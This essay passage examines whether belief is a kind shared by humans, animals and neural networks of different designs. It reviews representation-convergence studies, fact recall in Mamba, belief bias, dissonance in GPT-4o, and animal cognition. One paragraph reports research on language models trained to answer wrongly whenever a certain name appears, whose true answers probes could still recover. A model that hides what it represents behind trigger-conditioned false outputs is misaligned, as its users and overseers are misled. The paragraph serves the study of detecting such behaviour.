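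This is right about any one believer. But the generalisation that people try to bring about what they want holds whatever they want, so it can be true of two believers who share no contents. An alien with no concept of diamonds could still try to get the molybdenum it wants. So the bet doesn't depend on whether a network's concept of beer is exactly the same as ours, though particular beliefs would be much easier to compare if it were.

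Even a perfect match of concepts would not show that two systems have the same beliefs, or any beliefs. Two witnesses may agree on how similar any two colours are and still disagree about whether the getaway car was red. Laakso and Cottrell's result and the much larger studies that followed concern representation in general rather than belief in particular.

### The hypothesis that large models converge

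Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They took the name from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover something of the reality that casts them.

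Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by counting the nearest neighbours they share in a collection of captioned pictures. For a picture of a red bus, the two pictures that produce the most similar activity in the vision model might be of another bus and a fire engine. For its caption, the two captions that produce the most similar activity in the language model might be those of the same other bus and a tram. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the score is 0.5. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and averaged the scores over the whole collection.

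"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than models that did badly. The paper then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. The highest scores for this match were still only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

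Huh and colleagues offered an explanation that resembles Block's Disney principle. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the range of representations a network can learn, and a larger network is more likely to find one that works. If correct, this is the kind of explanation the bet requires, because it doesn't depend on any one architecture. They also recognised that systems that receive different information may never represent the world identically. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

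#### Correcting for size

Large models can appear alike merely because they are large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. Many measures of overall similarity give a positive score even to unrelated sets of points, and the score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 comparisons, and the best score may be high by chance.

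Their remedy was to shuffle the pairs, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times. Suppose that 95 per cent of the shuffled scores are below 0.3 and the real score is 0.4. The corrected score is the part of the remaining range that the real score covers:

(0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.14

After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall shape disappeared. On one standard measure of similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were more like vision models in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

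Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is also a measure of overall shape. The inflation can't have been large in their case, because they had 627 samples and at most ten dimensions. But their result may not carry over to large models. That would be a problem for Churchland, whose answer relied on the distances matching.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this. It found that after a correction for chance, models still agreed in the broad pattern of relations across a whole collection, and larger models generally agreed more. But agreement became much weaker as the test required a closer match between actual distances. Both studies conclude that models do not share exact distances, but they differ on how far the shared pattern extends.

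#### Coarse and fine agreement

A collection of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches for any one of them. If it includes only two cars, both models will probably choose each car as the other's nearest neighbour. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison between a vision model and a language model while enlarging the collection. The score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, continued to agree as the collection grew.

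For a car in a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. Both are valid matches, based on different features. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, at one for every hundred items, the agreement between the models held steady. So the two models share broad categories, such as cars and birds, but organise the members of each category differently.

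They also found that the newest language models were no closer to vision models than slightly older ones were. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the upward trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative enough. Even so, a vision model and a language model remained much less alike than two models of the same type.

#### Is the agreement learned?

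*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. A random network has learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone isn't evidence that networks share a model of it. Gröger and colleagues found that model size inflates this measure, among others, which may account for some of the random networks' score. The trained models resembled one another mostly in the layers that process the input, and most of all on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

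That finding matters for belief because a belief has to guide what the believer infers and does. Two models could represent a problem in much the same way but use the representation quite differently.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a convergence theorem for networks trained to predict their own representation of one view of something from another view. Two such networks trained on different kinds of data will arrive at representations that differ only by a rotation if both kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world. A rotation preserves every distance, so this is exactly the agreement Churchland wanted. Captions and photographs don't meet these conditions, since a caption rarely mentions the camera angle. The theorem therefore helps to explain why language and vision models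 agree only in part.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, in a criticism Fodor and Lepore would recognise, that similarity scores provide no rule for what a state represents, so they can't distinguish a shared picture of reality from a chance correlation. It recommends examining how networks use their representations in particular tasks.

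### Recalling facts without attention

Facts are closer to belief than neighbouring pictures are. The experiments that traced and edited single facts used transformers, in which attention lets each token draw on all the earlier ones. A state-space model instead reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which it updates at every token.

Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau applied the same methods to Mamba, a state-space model, in 2024. They disrupted the name of a subject, then restored parts of the model's activity. As in transformers, the strongest effects appeared at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. They could also insert a new fact with the same kind of change to the weights. They concluded that Mamba and a transformer of similar size recall facts in largely similar ways.

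In the same year, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose studied models trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. They reported that a probe could still recover the right answer from the internal activity of two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, as it had in transformers. This result bears on belief more directly than the location of a fact does, because the model's internal state differs from its output, as a person's belief differs from what they say when they lie.

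Neither result shows that believers of different designs form a natural kind. The pattern of recall that Sharma and colleagues found in Mamba was first found in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could hardly have passed Smolin and Wilder's test of coherent judgments and decisions. The pattern is therefore a property of language models in general rather than of believers in particular. Mamba is also fairly similar to the transformer. Both pass information up through a stack of layers and learn by predicting the next token of much the same text.

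### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Psychologists have known for decades that people confuse the question of whether an argument is valid with the question of whether its conclusion is true. "All birds have wings, and all ducks have wings, so all ducks are birds" is invalid, but many people accept it. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured the effect in 1983:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
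|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points, while validity raised it by 32. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that believability makes people readier to say "valid" without changing how well they reason. They disputed the cause of the effect but accepted that it occurs.

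In a 2024 study, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models and people three kinds of reasoning problem, including syllogisms. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Like people, the models did better when the content supported the logic than when it conflicted with it. However, when the task was to choose cards to test a rule, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

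This finding concerns belief in particular, since what the models took to be true affected what they inferred. It could also satisfy the first condition of the bet, because a system could make coherent judgments and choices without the habit. The second condition is doubtful. When Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family, the larger ones reasoned more logically than both the smaller ones and people, although they still made some human-like errors. If the effect shrinks as models improve, the models most likely to pass a test for belief will show it least.

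There might still be a common cause. People usually argue from true premises, and a valid argument from true premises always has a true conclusion. An implausible conclusion is therefore some evidence that the argument is flawed, and any reasoner with limited time could save effort by considering whether the conclusion is plausible.

### Changing one's mind after writing an essay

Another test adapts research on people who come to believe what they have said. In the usual version, participants write an essay against their own view, and some are reminded that they are free to refuse. According to cognitive dissonance theory, those who feel they chose to write it should change their attitude more, because they can't blame the experimenter.

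In 2025, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to give its own assessment of him. Its assessment moved toward the position in the essay, and more so when the instructions appeared to let it choose which essay to write.

The first part of the result is easy to explain, because the essay was still in the conversation and a model trained to continue text will tend to continue it consistently. That doesn't explain why choice should matter, but it isn't clear that choice matters in people either. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of the human experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote on a neutral subject, but being given a choice made no detectable difference.

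GPT-4o showed an effect that the largest study of people failed to find. Many psychology textbooks describe the effect, and language models train on such text. In this case the model seems to have matched what psychologists wrote about people better than it matched people. The failed replication also weakens the case for one of the psychological laws that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum took to govern belief. If people don't obey that law, they can't share it with believers of other designs.

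### The trouble with human text

A language model can learn a human habit of thought both from the writing of people who have it and from what psychologists write about it. The people who rate the model's answers may also prefer reasoning like their own. Agreement between models and people is therefore weak evidence about believers in general.

Millière and Buckner describe a similar worry about intelligence, that a system trained on so much of what people have produced could seem clever by parroting it. They reply that models demonstrably write sentences that don't appear in their training data, and that a model can memorise only so much. This answers the charge of mere repetition but doesn't help here, because a network can learn a *tendency* from human writing and apply it to problems nobody has written down. Lampinen and colleagues' new problems rule out memorised answers but not a learned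 habit of trusting plausible conclusions.

The studies of representation have less of this trouble. DINOv2, the vision model in most of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons, learned from pictures without captions. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions were closer to language models, but those trained without captions also showed some agreement. People still chose to photograph things like buses and birds, so part of what both kinds of model have learned may be what interests people.

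Researchers can separate the explanations by controlling the training text. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on sentences in which the verb stands next to its subject still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them, so the models were not copying examples they had seen. Researchers could study habits of belief in the same way by training a model on text about an invented world, generated by a program that labels arguments valid or invalid regardless of how plausible their conclusions are. If the model still preferred plausible conclusions, it could not have learned this preference from people.

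### Animals and agents without human text

Animals don't read, so any habits they share with us must come from something other than reading. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. The chimpanzees had to choose which of two containers held food. They received one piece of evidence before their first choice and another after it. They tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and stay when it was weaker. They also took account of later signs that the earlier evidence had been misleading.

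This is some of the best evidence that an animal without language has beliefs. But it adds little support for the bet, because a test for belief already requires the subject to respond to evidence.

A better candidate comes from capuchin monkeys. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that after a monkey chose between two kinds of sweet it liked equally, it preferred a third kind, which it had also liked equally, to the one it had rejected. The monkeys showed no such preference when the experimenters made the first choice. People behave in much the same way, though the concept of desire doesn't require it.

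The economist Keith Chen pointed out a flaw in such experiments. Suppose a monkey has a slight, fixed order of preference that nobody has noticed. If it chooses A over B, it could rank A, B and a third sweet, C, in three ways: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. It prefers C to B in two of the three, so we should expect it to choose C over B about two thirds of the time even if its preferences never change. Egan and her colleagues addressed this in 2010 by having monkeys choose between sweets they could not see, so that the choice could not reflect existing preferences. The monkeys still liked the sweets they had rejected less afterwards. A 2021 analysis of human experiments that avoid the same flaw found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

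This shared property concerns desire more than belief. Common descent is also an obvious explanation for it, since monkeys and people inherited similar brains. This confound limits the result in the same way that shared text does. An octopus would be a more informative subject, because its ancestors separated from ours before either lineage had a complex brain.

Artificial agents that learn by acting don't descend from humans or learn from human text. The clearest results come from board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed in 2022 that probes could recover many human chess concepts, such as king safety, from its activity. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people, so it presumably acquired them because they help to win games.

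Chess is a narrow domain, though, and having a concept is not the same as having a belief. Researchers have begun to extend the comparison to world models, networks that predict how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) asks whether learning to make such predictions leads different networks to the same internal structure, and describes the question as largely unexplored. World models would suit a test of the bet, because an agent that uses one has to combine an estimate of how things are with a goal.
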